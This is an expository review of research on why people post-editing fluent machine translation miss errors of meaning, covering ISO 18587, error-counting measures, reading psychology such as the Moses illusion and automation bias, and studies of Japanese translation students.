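# Why reviewers of fluent machine text miss errors of meaning

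## What post-editing is, and how missed errors are counted

In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation with the original text at hand. It is now a common form of translation work, and people do much the same kind of checking on the summaries, answers and reports that language models write. Researchers who study post-editing repeatedly find that reviewers repair grammar and style but leave in place some sentences that read well and state the wrong thing.

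Suppose a hospital leaflet contains the French sentence below and a machine translates it as follows.

> Source text: *Il ne faut pas interrompre le traitement avant l'opération.*
>
> Machine translation: *Treatment must be stopped before the operation.*

The French sentence is an instruction to patients not to stop their treatment, but the machine translated it into English as an instruction to stop. The English is grammatical, suits a leaflet, and is medically believable, since surgeons do ask patients to stop taking certain drugs before an operation. Even a careful reader can't find the error without comparing the English with the French. If the machine had written "Treatment must is stopped", any reader would have caught the mistake without knowing French.

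### The terms

The term "post-editing" dates from the early years of machine translation, when a user would send a text to the system, wait for the translation and edit it afterwards (O'Brien, 2022, *How to deal with errors in machine translation*). The international standard for the work, ISO 18587 (*Translation services*, 2017), has two levels: full post-editing, which aims at a product comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing, which aims at "a merely comprehensible text". ISO defines revision, the neighbouring task, as a bilingual examination of a translation against its source, though translators mostly use the word for checking a translation done by another person.

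The terms "light" and "full" post-editing describe the quality of the finished text. Even light post-editing can involve heavy editing, because very bad output may need it just to become comprehensible. Nunziatini and Marg (2020), of the translation company Welocalize, report in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* that clients and post-editors often take the terms to mean the amount of editing, so that good Spanish output would need light post-editing and poor Finnish output would need full post-editing.

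All the research refers to two qualities of a translation, fluency and adequacy. Fluency is how well-formed the text is in its own language, and adequacy is how much of the source's meaning it conveys. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to a 1993 paper by White and colleagues on the evaluation of translation systems. The constructed sentence is perfectly fluent but has almost no adequacy. Errors divide similarly into surface errors (grammar, spelling, punctuation, style), which a reader can see in the translation alone, and meaning errors (wrong, missing or added content), which a reader usually needs the source to detect.

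Errors of meaning and errors of language are not always easy to separate in practice. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, sort errors in French translations of scientific abstracts into "content transfer" errors, such as omissions, additions and distortions, and "language" errors, such as faulty syntax or agreement. They count wrong terminology as a language error, although a wrong technical term can change a sentence's meaning. Readers have to check how each study classified terminology errors before comparing counts of meaning errors across studies.

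Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Minder and colleagues use four grades from a widely used error scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, each with a weight:

- neutral (0): a better wording exists, but the translation is not really wrong;
- minor (1): a slight effect that leaves comprehension intact;
- major (5): the error affects comprehension, readability or relevance;
- critical (25): the content is completely false or unusable.

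With these weights, a leaflet with twenty misplaced commas scores 20 penalty points and a leaflet with one reversed instruction scores 25. A plain count of errors would rank the first leaflet as worse, with twenty errors to one. Minder and colleagues add that a critical error calls for total rewriting, but not every critical error does, since the constructed sentence can be corrected by adding the word "not".

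The amount of editing is also a poor guide to the quality of a review. Nunziatini and Marg's company measures it by edit distance, a count of the changes between the raw and edited texts. An unusually high value suggests over-editing, and an unusually low one under-editing. This is a sensible way to detect careless work in bulk, but the value would barely change if a reviewer restored the missing "not".

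### From clumsy machines to fluent ones

The mix of errors in machine translation has changed with the technology. Statistical systems, introduced in the 1990s, built each sentence from short phrases, choosing likely translations from large collections of existing translations. The phrases often fitted together badly, leaving untranslated words, odd prepositions or broken syntax. Neural systems produce the sentence with a network that learns from whole sentence pairs, and the result usually sounds natural. Google moved its public translation service to a neural system in 2016. Yamada's *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* cites the company's own tests, in which the new system made on average 60% fewer errors than the old one when translating simple, isolated English sentences into French and German.

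The clumsiness was useful to reviewers. When a sentence was garbled, they had to check the source to find out what it meant, and they might notice a meaning error as they did so. Neural output has fewer garbled sentences to prompt this check, but it still contains meaning errors.

Large language models are the latest step in machine translation. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had a language model translate 18 British editorials into French under two prompts, and master's students post-edited one of them. The prompt that asked for more varied words and syntax produced measurably more varied French. Users can now request a richer style, but that doesn't make the content more faithful.

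### What ISO 18587 asks of a post-editor

ISO's short definition of the verb "post-edit", to "edit and correct machine translation output", leaves out the source text. According to ISO's clause on the process, however, post-editing involves three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. The purposes ISO lists begin with checking accuracy and comprehensibility.

Nunziatini and Marg list ISO's detailed requirements alongside three other sets of guidelines. For full post-editing, ISO requires a text with no additions or omissions and with correct grammar, syntax and meaning. The text must also follow the client's terminology, the rules of spelling and formatting, and a style suited to the type of text. The post-editor should restructure sentences whose meaning is wrong or unclear, and the result should be indistinguishable from human translation. Light post-editing drops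 the style requirement, but the post-editor must still avoid additions and omissions and restructure sentences with an incorrect meaning. Leaving "must be stopped" in the leaflet would therefore fail even the light requirements.

At both levels, however, the post-editor is also required to use as much of the machine's output as possible. This makes commercial sense, because rewriting sound sentences wastes the time the machine saved. But it also makes leaving a sentence alone the default, and a fluent sentence gives no visible reason to change it.

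Yamada notes that ISO expects post-editors to have the same six skills as translators, including translation, research and knowledge of the subject. ISO also expects them to have a general knowledge of the technology and "a basic understanding of common errors that an MT system makes". Yamada thinks this last requirement is harder to meet than it looks, since different systems make different errors and the systems change quickly. According to Nunziatini and Marg, ISO does not say how many people should check a text, though many clients still require a second reader in their contracts.

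The 2017 edition of ISO 18587 is still valid in October 2026, but a successor is close. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an account from the standards committee of a British association of language companies, reports that a formal review in 2022 ended without a decision to revise, but that national experts began a revision anyway in October 2023. They wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to cover language models, and understood at the time that the rules forbade a change of title. The draft nevertheless has the new title. DIN's *Translation services* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, invites public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The draft covers human post-editing, as DIN summarises it, while the 2017 text covers "full, human post-editing". The changes Crossley lists concern customer requirements, risk assessment and a test of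 whether a text suits post-editing, and none deals specifically with errors that fluent wording hides.

### Where a review can fail

When a meaning error survives a review, at least four different things may have happened.

An error of meaning can remain after review because the reviewer never looked at the source sentence, or looked but noticed nothing, through haste or a false belief about the language. For example, French *éventuellement* means "possibly", but a reviewer who thinks it means "eventually" will see "eventually" in the translation and accept it. Another reviewer may notice a problem but not know how to fix it, and so leave the sentence alone or make it vaguer. Another may confidently make a correction that is also wrong.

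Yamada's study has a case of this last kind. The source said that Steve Jobs "was credited" in *Toy Story* as an executive producer, but the machine's Japanese translation said he became a member. Some students changed this to say that he had invested money, which is a reasonable guess about Jobs but not what the source says. In another sentence, an executive "turned to" the company NeXT, and the machine translation said he moved there. Most students left that unchanged. Yamada classifies the two cases with a scheme from an earlier study of student translators, first by whether the translator paid attention to the problem at all, and then by what went wrong. He infers attention from how much the students edited each sentence, so when a student left a sentence unchanged, he cannot tell whether the student skipped the source or read it and saw no conflict. Distinguishing the two would require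 eye-tracking or an interview.

Some marking schemes record part of this information. In a manual for translation teachers, Lefer, Piette and Bodart sort what a post-editor did into seven kinds of edit: value-adding, successful, unnecessary, incomplete, error-introducing, unsuccessful and missing. An unsuccessful edit suggests that the reviewer stopped at the right place, but we can't tell from a missing edit why the reviewer left the error in.

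Superficial proofreading, in which the reviewer checks the wording without reading the source, is different from over-trust. Over-trust is the belief that the output is more accurate than it is, and either can occur without the other. A translator who distrusts machines may still correct the English prepositions without looking at the French, while one who thinks machines excellent may compare every sentence because the contract requires it. Xiao and colleagues found a related gap between belief and behaviour among 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. People who knew no Spanish often relied on faulty translations because they had no way to judge them, not because they assumed the translations were correct. Psychologists have suggested that automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion in place of one's own check) may explain over-trust, and that processing fluency (the ease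 with which a reader takes in a text) may explain superficial reading. A warning about the machine's mistakes may therefore change a reviewer's belief without changing how they read.

### Counting what reviewers miss

The usual measure is the correction rate:

correction rate = errors correctly repaired ÷ errors in the machine text

The rate of missed errors depends on which errors are included in the total. Yamada counts only major errors, and a study that also counted minor ones would get a different rate from the same edited texts. The total also depends on the annotators who list the errors, who can miss some themselves. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting errors in the text, so that they know the total in advance.

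The number of errors left is what matters to readers of the final text. It equals the errors in the machine text, minus those the reviewer repaired, plus any the reviewer introduced.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound passages that a reviewer marks or changes as if they were wrong. Without it, a high detection rate can mean little, because a reviewer who marks every sentence finds every error. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences contain a meaning error. One reviewer marks 6 of those 10 and 2 of the 90 sound sentences, while another marks 8 of the 10 and 27 of the 90. The second reviewer finds more errors but has a false-alarm rate of 30%, compared with about 2% for the first, and fewer than a quarter of the second reviewer's 35 marks are correct. If these were one person's results before and after a training course, the course might have done little more than make that person more suspicious.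 The false-alarm rate is harder to measure in real post-editing, because a translator may change a sound sentence out of preference, without thinking it wrong.

The correction rate and the number of errors left can move in opposite directions. In the invented figures below, the same reviewer checks two machines' versions of the same text and repairs 90% of the surface errors and 50% of the meaning errors in each.

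| | Clumsy machine | Fluent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Surface errors in the output | 40 | 10 |
| Surface errors repaired | 36 | 9 |
| Meaning errors in the output | 10 | 8 |
| Meaning errors repaired | 5 | 4 |
| Correction rate | 41 of 50 (82%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Errors left | 9 | 5 |
| Meaning errors among those left | 5 | 4 |

The correction rate drops by ten points although the reviewer works exactly as well as before. The overall rate is an average of the rates for surface errors (90%) and errors of meaning (50%), weighted by the share of each type. For the clumsy machine, where four errors in five are surface errors, it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. For the fluent machine, it is about 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 50% = 72%. The rate is lower because the errors the fluent machine avoids are mostly surface errors, which are easier to catch. The final text is better, with 5 errors instead of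 9, but 4 of those 5 are errors of meaning. Similarly, Yamada's students corrected a smaller share of the errors in neural output than an earlier group had in statistical output, but left about half as many major errors.

The mix can also shift within meaning errors. If a new machine gets the easy sentences right, the remaining meaning errors are in the hard ones, and the 50% in the table would also fall. This seems to have partly happened in Yamada's text, where the two sentences that caused the most trouble in the neural output had also caused the most in the statistical output.

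A low correction rate on its own is therefore weak evidence of inattention. It can also result from the mix of errors, the difficulty of the sentences, or a reviewer who compared every line but did not know what *éventuellement* means. A fairly direct way to tell these causes apart is to point out the missed error afterwards and ask the reviewer to fix it. Reviewers who can fix it had the knowledge but didn't notice the error, while those who can't would have left it in however closely they read.

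## Psychological explanations for reading form and missing meaning

Four lines of research in psychology could help explain why reviewers miss errors they know how to fix. Readers may settle for a rough meaning, take easy reading as a sign of truth, search for the wrong kind of error, or leave the checking to the machine. Reviewers may instead miss errors because they have a weak grasp of the source language.

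Little of this research was designed to study post-editing. In most of the experiments, participants read single sentences or questions that the researchers had written in one language, with only their own memory to check them against. A post-editor has two texts on the screen, so applying the results to post-editing is an inference, and a safer one for some of the four explanations than for others.

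### Settling for a rough meaning

If a researcher asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on this "Moses illusion" in 1981, and Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise them in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020). Participants were warned that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable, but they still gave the illusory answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. A second experiment turned the questions into true-or-false statements and moved the wrong name to the front, and the rate fell to 26.5%. In a third, Erickson and Mattson varied the name. Participants tended to miss names close to Noah in meaning, while "Nixon" eliminated the illusion.

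The explanation with most support, according to Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, is a check in two passes:

1. The reader takes in the words and forms a rough idea of the topic.
2. The reader compares that idea with memory, matching some features and skipping others.
3. If enough features match, the reader accepts the sentence and moves on to whatever the task requires.
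4. Only a poor match sets off a second, careful look at the individual words.

Moses passes the first check because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water. Nixon has none of these features, so the reader looks again.

Whether readers notice a wrong word can depend more on how well it fits its setting than on what it means. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of such experiments. In one, Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the question was about an air crash, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was about a bicycle crash. People expect deaths in an air crash, so burial fits that setting. In another version, the question was about the "surviving dead", a phrase that contradicts itself, and only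 23% objected.

Fernanda Ferreira's work extended the idea from single words to grammar. In experiments she published in 2003, students heard short sentences and named who did the action or who it was done to. They made more mistakes with passive sentences than with active ones, especially when the passives were implausible. After hearing "The dog was bitten by the man", for example, some listeners thought the dog had bitten the man. Ferreira and her colleagues call the result a "good-enough" representation. The listener builds a meaning that is adequate most of the time, partly from the grammar and partly from what usually happens.

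The leaflet sentence from the previous section, "Treatment must be stopped before the operation", could easily pass a check of this kind. Treatment, stopping and operations belong together, and the French source contains the same three ideas. The two sentences differ only in the negation, so a reviewer who reads both roughly may miss the error even after looking at the source. This last point is a guess, since participants in the Moses experiments did not compare two texts, but it is a reasonable one because the mechanism does not require the second item to be a memory.

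Ignorance does not explain the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people online 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Each question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Afterwards they tested whether participants knew the fact behind each question, for example by asking who had taken the animals onto the Ark. Excluding the questions whose facts a participant did not know lowered the share of illusory answers only from 54% to 52%.

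Carelessness also explains little of it. In another experiment, 315 students answered similar questions, and some gained or lost 30 cents with each answer, for a possible total of €12. Students fell for 48% of the distorted questions with no money at stake and 40% with the highest stakes. The trend was statistically reliable, but the number of correct answers did not rise significantly. If the same holds for post-editing, paying reviewers more or urging them to concentrate would remove only a small part of the problem.

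Instructions have a larger effect in Büttner's table. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997) asked people whether questions were accurately phrased. The illusion rate was 18.3% when the researchers stressed accuracy and 32.9% when they gave speed and accuracy equal weight. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) found that people who only had to look for distortions caught 62% of them, while people who also had to answer the questions caught 40%. Post-editors are closer to the second group because they have to improve the wording while checking the meaning. Refreshing people's knowledge beforehand had little effect. In Reder and Kusbit's experiments (1991), participants fell for 31% of the distorted questions when they had just studied the relevant facts and 35% when they had not.

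Drawing attention to the wrong word works better. When Brédart and Docquier (1989) underlined and capitalized it, 13.5% of answers showed the illusion, whereas underlining another word left the rate at 31.7%. Kamas and colleagues also capitalized the wrong word and found a similar but smaller improvement. Part of that improvement, and in one experiment probably all of it, came from participants being more willing to call any question distorted. Some of the apparent gain in detection from highlighting may therefore come from readers flagging more questions overall, including correct ones.

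### Taking ease of reading as a sign of truth

According to the shallow-comprehension account, readers accept a sentence because its content fits. Research on processing fluency adds that they may accept it because it was easy to read, whatever its content. Song and Schwarz argue that people correctly believe familiar material is easier to take in than new material, but mistake ease for familiarity when a text is easy for some other reason. Readers then scrutinize a claim less because it seems familiar, which suggests to them that others share it and that it is likely to be true.

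The standard demonstration that ease of reading affects judgments of truth comes from Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder ones true at chance level and the easier ones true significantly more often than chance. The colour of the text has nothing to do with where a city is, so the result is hard to explain except by ease of reading.

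The effect was small, however, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has an effect of about 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010). How people interpret ease of processing also seems to depend on what they are asked. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can raise judgements of fakeness as well. A reviewer told to look for falsehoods may treat an easy sentence differently from a reviewer told to confirm that the text is sound.

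Song and Schwarz connected this research with the Moses illusion by varying the font of the questions. They gave 32 students one distorted question, about Moses, and one undistorted question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Some students read both in black Arial and the others in a grey script font.

| | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "two" to the Moses question | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
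| Said the Moses question had no answer | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Answered "Switzerland" to the sound question | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Fewer students fell for the Moses question in the hard font, but fewer also answered the question about Switzerland correctly. The students trusted their first answer less, whether or not it was right. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Joshua and the whale, the hard font again reduced the illusion, from 47% to 23%, but the loss on the Swiss question was no longer statistically significant. The samples were small and each person saw only one distorted question, so these results are weak support for printing translations in a hard-to-read font.

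If this explanation is right, reviewers of machine text will miss the same meaning error more often in a smooth sentence than in an awkward one, and they will make needless changes to awkward sentences. Knowing that a machine wrote the text should make no difference unless the reviewer also attributes the smoothness to the machine. Song and Schwarz expect the font effect to disappear once people notice the font, because people then attribute the difficulty to it. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks "this reads well because these systems always write well" should stop treating the ease as evidence about content. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

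These experiments are only weak evidence about post-editing, for two reasons. First, researchers have mostly varied how a text looks or sounds. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of an accent. A machine translation, however, is easy to read because of its syntax and choice of words. The nearest evidence is a study of proverbs by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), cited by Song and Schwarz, in which people accepted "woes unite foes" as true more readily than the same claim without the rhyme. Second, participants were judging whether a statement was true of the world, often with no other information. A post-editor has to judge whether a sentence agrees with its source, and a true sentence can still be a mistranslation.

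### Searching for the wrong kind of error

Eye-movement studies show that people read differently when they are checking a text. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones. Kaakinen and Hyönä (2010), in *Task Effects on Eye Movements During Reading*, recorded the eye movements of 37 people who read sentences either to understand them or to proofread them, and found that this difference was larger during proofreading. *One page of text* repeats the comparison with whole pages. People checking the spelling focused more on the words than on what they meant. They took longer than people reading normally, made shorter jumps between words, and scored lower on comprehension afterwards.

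The readers who checked spelling spent more time on the page but understood less of it, so spending longer on a text does not guarantee that someone has attended to its meaning.

In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) asked whether proofreaders simply read more carefully or adapt to the errors they expect. Participants first read sentences for comprehension and then proofread others for typing errors. The errors were non-words in one experiment ("trcak" for "track") and real words in the wrong place in the other ("trial" for "trail"). The researchers measured eye movements on sentences without errors, so any difference came from what the readers were looking for.

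In both experiments, the effect of word frequency grew during proofreading. The effect of predictability, which is how far the preceding words lead a reader to expect a particular word, grew only when participants were looking for wrong words. This makes sense because a reader can reject "trcak" by looking at the letters but has to relate "trial" to the rest of the sentence to reject it. The proofreaders seem to have done little checking beyond what the expected errors required, since being more careful in general should have increased both effects in both experiments.

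To catch a mistranslation, a reviewer must also compare the text with the source. The word "trial" looks odd in a sentence about a mountain path, but the mistranslation "must be stopped" looks normal in a leaflet about surgery. An experienced proofreader's habits may even hinder a post-editor here. Someone who sees the job as correcting the English will check agreement, prepositions and phrasing, find a few things to fix, and reasonably feel that the sentence is finished.

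This explanation predicts that instructions matter a great deal if they change what the reviewer looks for. Telling reviewers to "be careful" should make them inspect the words more closely, whereas telling them to "check that every negation in the French is in the English" should change how they read. Extra time without a new instruction should lead mostly to more surface corrections. Marking the erroneous words without explaining the error should help less than one might hope, because a reviewer in the habit of polishing may respond to a mark on "must be stopped" by writing "should be discontinued". These predictions should apply equally to human translations.

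In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, readers underlined the mistakes they saw in texts with naturally occurring errors, and they noticed some types of grammar error more than others. A low correction rate for meaning errors should therefore be compared with the rate for surface errors that people actually see. Studies also conflict on whether knowing a text beforehand helps a proofreader. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reviews studies in which a prior reading made people faster and more accurate, and another in which errors became harder to detect as the text became more familiar. In further work, typing out a passage beforehand helped people notice misspellings in it, but writing their own essay from its content did not. This research leaves open whether a post-editor should read the whole source first.

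### Leaving the checking to the machine

The three explanations so far apply equally to text written by people. Research on automation, which began with pilots and plant operators, examines what people do when a machine has done part of their job. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and proposed a single account of complacency and bias, which researchers had usually studied separately.

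Complacency is insufficient monitoring. It occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Because the machine is usually right, checking it seldom reveals an error, so people shift their attention to where it seems more useful and are not watching when the machine fails. People with automation bias may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that attention is central to both, that practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

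In post-editing, a complacent reviewer would not look at the French, having learned from many correct sentences that checking is a waste of time. A reviewer with automation bias might look, feel unsure about *il ne faut pas*, and rely on the machine's translation to decide what it means.

How common automation bias is depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments in which an AI system gives advice, often with reasons. Nine of them found automation bias, and the four that did not all used specialists working on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, on matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others used specialists on realistic tasks and found much weaker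 evidence of bias. The survey suggests that many participants may have had no reason to review the advice properly. These findings fit poorly with the older conclusion that experts are as susceptible as anyone, and they are a reason not to assume that results from online workers apply to professional translators.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of those cases. In the other 38, the experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one, which the study reports as an automation bias of about 7%. Because that percentage is based on all assessments, including those in which the AI gave good advice, the rate for bad advice alone must be higher. Time pressure left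 the frequency at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These figures are only descriptive because the sample had become too small for the planned statistical tests.

Language models have a similar effect. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered a question, discussed it with a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. They moved towards the model's answer, but less so when it was wrong, which suggests that they were weighing what they read to some extent. They were no more accurate than the model alone. Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers did not raise accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model's own answer was wrong.

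In both of these experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. A post-editor usually sees the machine's version first and has no earlier judgement to defend. That version might therefore have a stronger influence, as in anchoring, where a first figure draws later estimates towards it, though anchoring experiments typically concern numbers rather than sentences. More relevant is a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their texts and in their own views. This is evidence that suggested wording can influence a writer, but not that errors in a draft are harder for an editor to notice.

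The report also describes an experiment that resembles post-editing more closely than the others. Its 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Effort is relevant to translation because a misplaced comma takes one keystroke to fix, while fixing a reversed instruction in a smooth sentence means reading the source and rewriting. This evidence suggests that a reviewer could skip meaning errors partly because they take more effort to repair, which doesn't require any illusion.

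### Where the predictions differ

The next table applies each explanation to a reviewer of machine text. Its entries are inferences from the experiments above, and the instructions row depends on which instruction the reviewer gets.

| Change | Rough meaning | Ease taken as truth | Wrong search | Reliance on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to check meaning | Helps in part | May help, by changing what ease suggests | Helps most, if specific | Helps little |
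| More time | Helps a little | Helps a little | Mostly more surface corrections | Helps if other tasks were competing |
| Belief that a machine wrote the text | No effect | No effect, unless it explains the ease | No effect | More or fewer misses, depending on trust |
| Rougher wording around the same error | Little effect | Fewer misses, more false alarms | More misses | Fewer misses, as trust falls |
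| A pointer to the wrong words | Helps a lot | Helps | Helps if it says what is wrong | Helps, but unmarked text may get less attention |

All four explanations predict that the errors reviewers miss will be well-formed and suited to the topic, and that reviewers will miss fewer errors when these are accurately marked. Observing either result therefore does not favour any one explanation. Actual software highlights complicate the second result because they can be wrong.

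The cleanest test is to give two groups of reviewers the same text and tell only one group that a machine wrote it. A difference in the errors they miss would point to reliance on the machine, since the other three explanations concern the text and the task, which are the same for both groups. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the effects of trusting and distrusting machines could cancel out, so the researcher would have to ask reviewers about their attitudes first.

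Changing the wording is harder to do well. The ease explanation predicts that a reviewer will catch "must be stopped" more often in a clumsy sentence, while the search explanation predicts that the clumsiness will use up the reviewer's attention. But the sentence must still be understandable, or reviewers will go to the source just to make sense of it, as they did with statistical output. Researchers would also need to count how often reviewers change correct sentences, because the font experiments suggest that some of the gain would come from general suspicion.

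Varying the error itself separates the explanations less well than it first appears. Readers would catch a translation that said "Treatment must be painted before the operation", just as they catch Nixon, and the rough-meaning account predicts this. But Song and Schwarz argue that a word that fits the topic is also easier to process, so their ease-of-reading account would predict the same result. The two explanations may describe one process at different levels, with readers using ease of reading to judge whether a second look is worthwhile.

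Eye-tracking can help distinguish complacency from other explanations for the same missed error. A complacent reviewer skips the French sentence or passes over it too quickly to read it. If the reviewer's eyes rest on *ne faut pas* and the reviewer still leaves "must be stopped", complacency is an unlikely cause, and a rough reading of both sentences or a poor knowledge of French becomes more likely. Asking the reviewer afterwards to translate those three words would help to decide between those two explanations.

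## Which machine errors translation students leave in

Translation teachers are well placed to study missed errors because they can give a whole class the same machine translation to post-edit, then check which of the machine's errors remain in the texts students hand in. Unlike the participants in most of the psychological experiments, these students have a source text to check against. But they are still learning the source language, so even when they read carefully, they may leave an error in because they can't recognise it.

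### A lower correction rate and a better text

Yamada ran the same exercise with two generations of Google Translate. Forty-three students from two universities post-edited a statistical Japanese translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs in 2014. In the later study, published in 2019, 28 students at Kansai University post-edited a neural translation of the same passage. Both groups scored about 800 out of 990 on the TOEIC, an English test. All the students were taking a practical translation course, but neither group was specialising in translation. The Kansai students had a week to do the work at home, and Yamada asked for full post-editing.

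| | Statistical output (2014) | Neural output (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine text | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the machine text | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, average per student | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors left, average per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Correction rate for major errors | 77.7% | 68% |
| Lowest and highest student | 41% and 93% | 40% and 90% |

If the second group had corrected major errors at the first group's rate, it would have left 2.2 of the 10 instead of 3.2. Its lower correction rate therefore left about one more major error per text. At the first group's rate, the better machine alone would have reduced the number of major errors left by 4.7, from 6.9 to 2.2.

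The two rates are also hard to compare because the machine texts had different numbers of errors. An error that every student misses lowers the correction rate by ten points when there are 10 errors to find, but by only about three points when there are 31. The two sentences that gave both groups the most trouble accounted for 52% of the errors students left in the neural version. Two other sentences were difficult only in the statistical version, because the neural system translated them correctly.

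The correction rate may not have fallen at all. In his abstract, Yamada describes the second group's error correction as poorer, but in his conclusion he finds no significant difference in the correction rate, and he reports no statistical test of it. The groups also came from different universities, several years apart, and worked on a single text. The abstract and conclusion also differ on whether neural output helps students reach professional quality. Yamada says in the abstract that it doesn't, which fits the figures better, since his benchmark is a correction rate of 85%. That benchmark is just the average that Comparin and Mendes found in 2017 for English–Italian post-editing in a business setting. They also found that post-editing reduced fluency errors but left a relatively high number of accuracy errors.

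The students with neural output edited significantly less than those with statistical output, scoring 0.210 against 0.247 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. But both groups found the work about equally hard. The neural group put it at 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, and the statistical group at 75%. Yamada infers that the students with neural output spent more effort on each edit, and he tries to explain this by the kinds of error the machine made.

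The students had also translated another passage without a machine, and 42% of their errors in it were distortions of content. The neural system's errors were distributed in much the same way. The statistical system made many other kinds of error, such as untranslated words, wrong particles and over-literal phrases, which students find easy to spot. Yamada concludes that students could make up for the statistical system's weaknesses but share those of the neural system. If that is right, fluency is only part of the problem, because a student who would have misread a phrase when translating alone has no better reading to compare with the machine's.

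### Inattention or missing knowledge

The sentence that caused the most trouble said that an executive "turned to" NeXT, and the machine translated this as him moving to NeXT. The executive is Gil Amelio, who ran Apple in 1996, when it had failed to deliver its own new operating system, and NeXT was the company Jobs had founded. The Japanese reads naturally and is believable, since executives do leave companies after a failed project. Yamada adds that even a student who sees the problem needs some knowledge of the events to find a suitable Japanese verb.

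Yamada explains such cases with a scheme that he and his colleagues (Onishi and others, 2017) drew from interviews with student translators about their own mistranslations. They identified five causes, which the table below lists using Yamada's names for them. The last column is an inference about what would happen if a teacher pointed to the phrase.

| Cause | What happens | Did the student attend to the problem? | Would a pointer help? |
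|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The student could have understood the phrase but misreads it | No | Yes |
| Incorrectly learned | The student has always had the wrong meaning in mind | No | Only with a dictionary |
| No correct solution | The student sees the difficulty and settles for something vague | Yes | No |
| Wrong assumption | The student sees the difficulty and guesses wrongly | Yes | Only if it shows that the guess is wrong |
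| Elaborating further | The student understands the source but spoils the wording | Yes | Perhaps |

In this scheme, the first two causes both leave the student unaware of any problem, but only the first is a lapse of attention. With the second, a student who has learned that "turn to" means "move to" can compare every word of the two texts and find nothing wrong. The scheme describes people translating from scratch, and post-editing seems to add another possibility, which is that a student who doesn't know the phrase may accept the machine's version as a definition of it.

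Yamada infers why the two difficult sentences were difficult from how much students edited them. They changed less of the "turned to" sentence than of the average sentence (0.150 against 0.210), so he thinks most were unaware of the error, probably because they had learned the phrase wrongly. They changed more of the sentence saying that Jobs "was credited" in *Toy Story* than average (0.245), so he thinks they noticed that error but couldn't fix it.

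This is weak evidence of what the students noticed, because the figure covers a whole sentence, and a student can rewrite half of a sentence without touching the verb. The "turned to" sentence also seems to have contained several errors. If the 38% refers to major errors, it amounts to about 34 of the roughly 90 that the 28 students left, or more than one per student. Yamada's account of the other sentence is also inconsistent. He writes in one place that few students could detect the error in "credited", and in another that most were aware of it and revised it wrongly.

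He concludes more firmly that both errors come from the students' limited English and would have troubled them in ordinary translation too. The 2014 study offers some support. Students with poor translation grades were poor post-editors, while those with good grades were only sometimes good post-editors. Knowing the language therefore seems necessary for post-editing but not sufficient.

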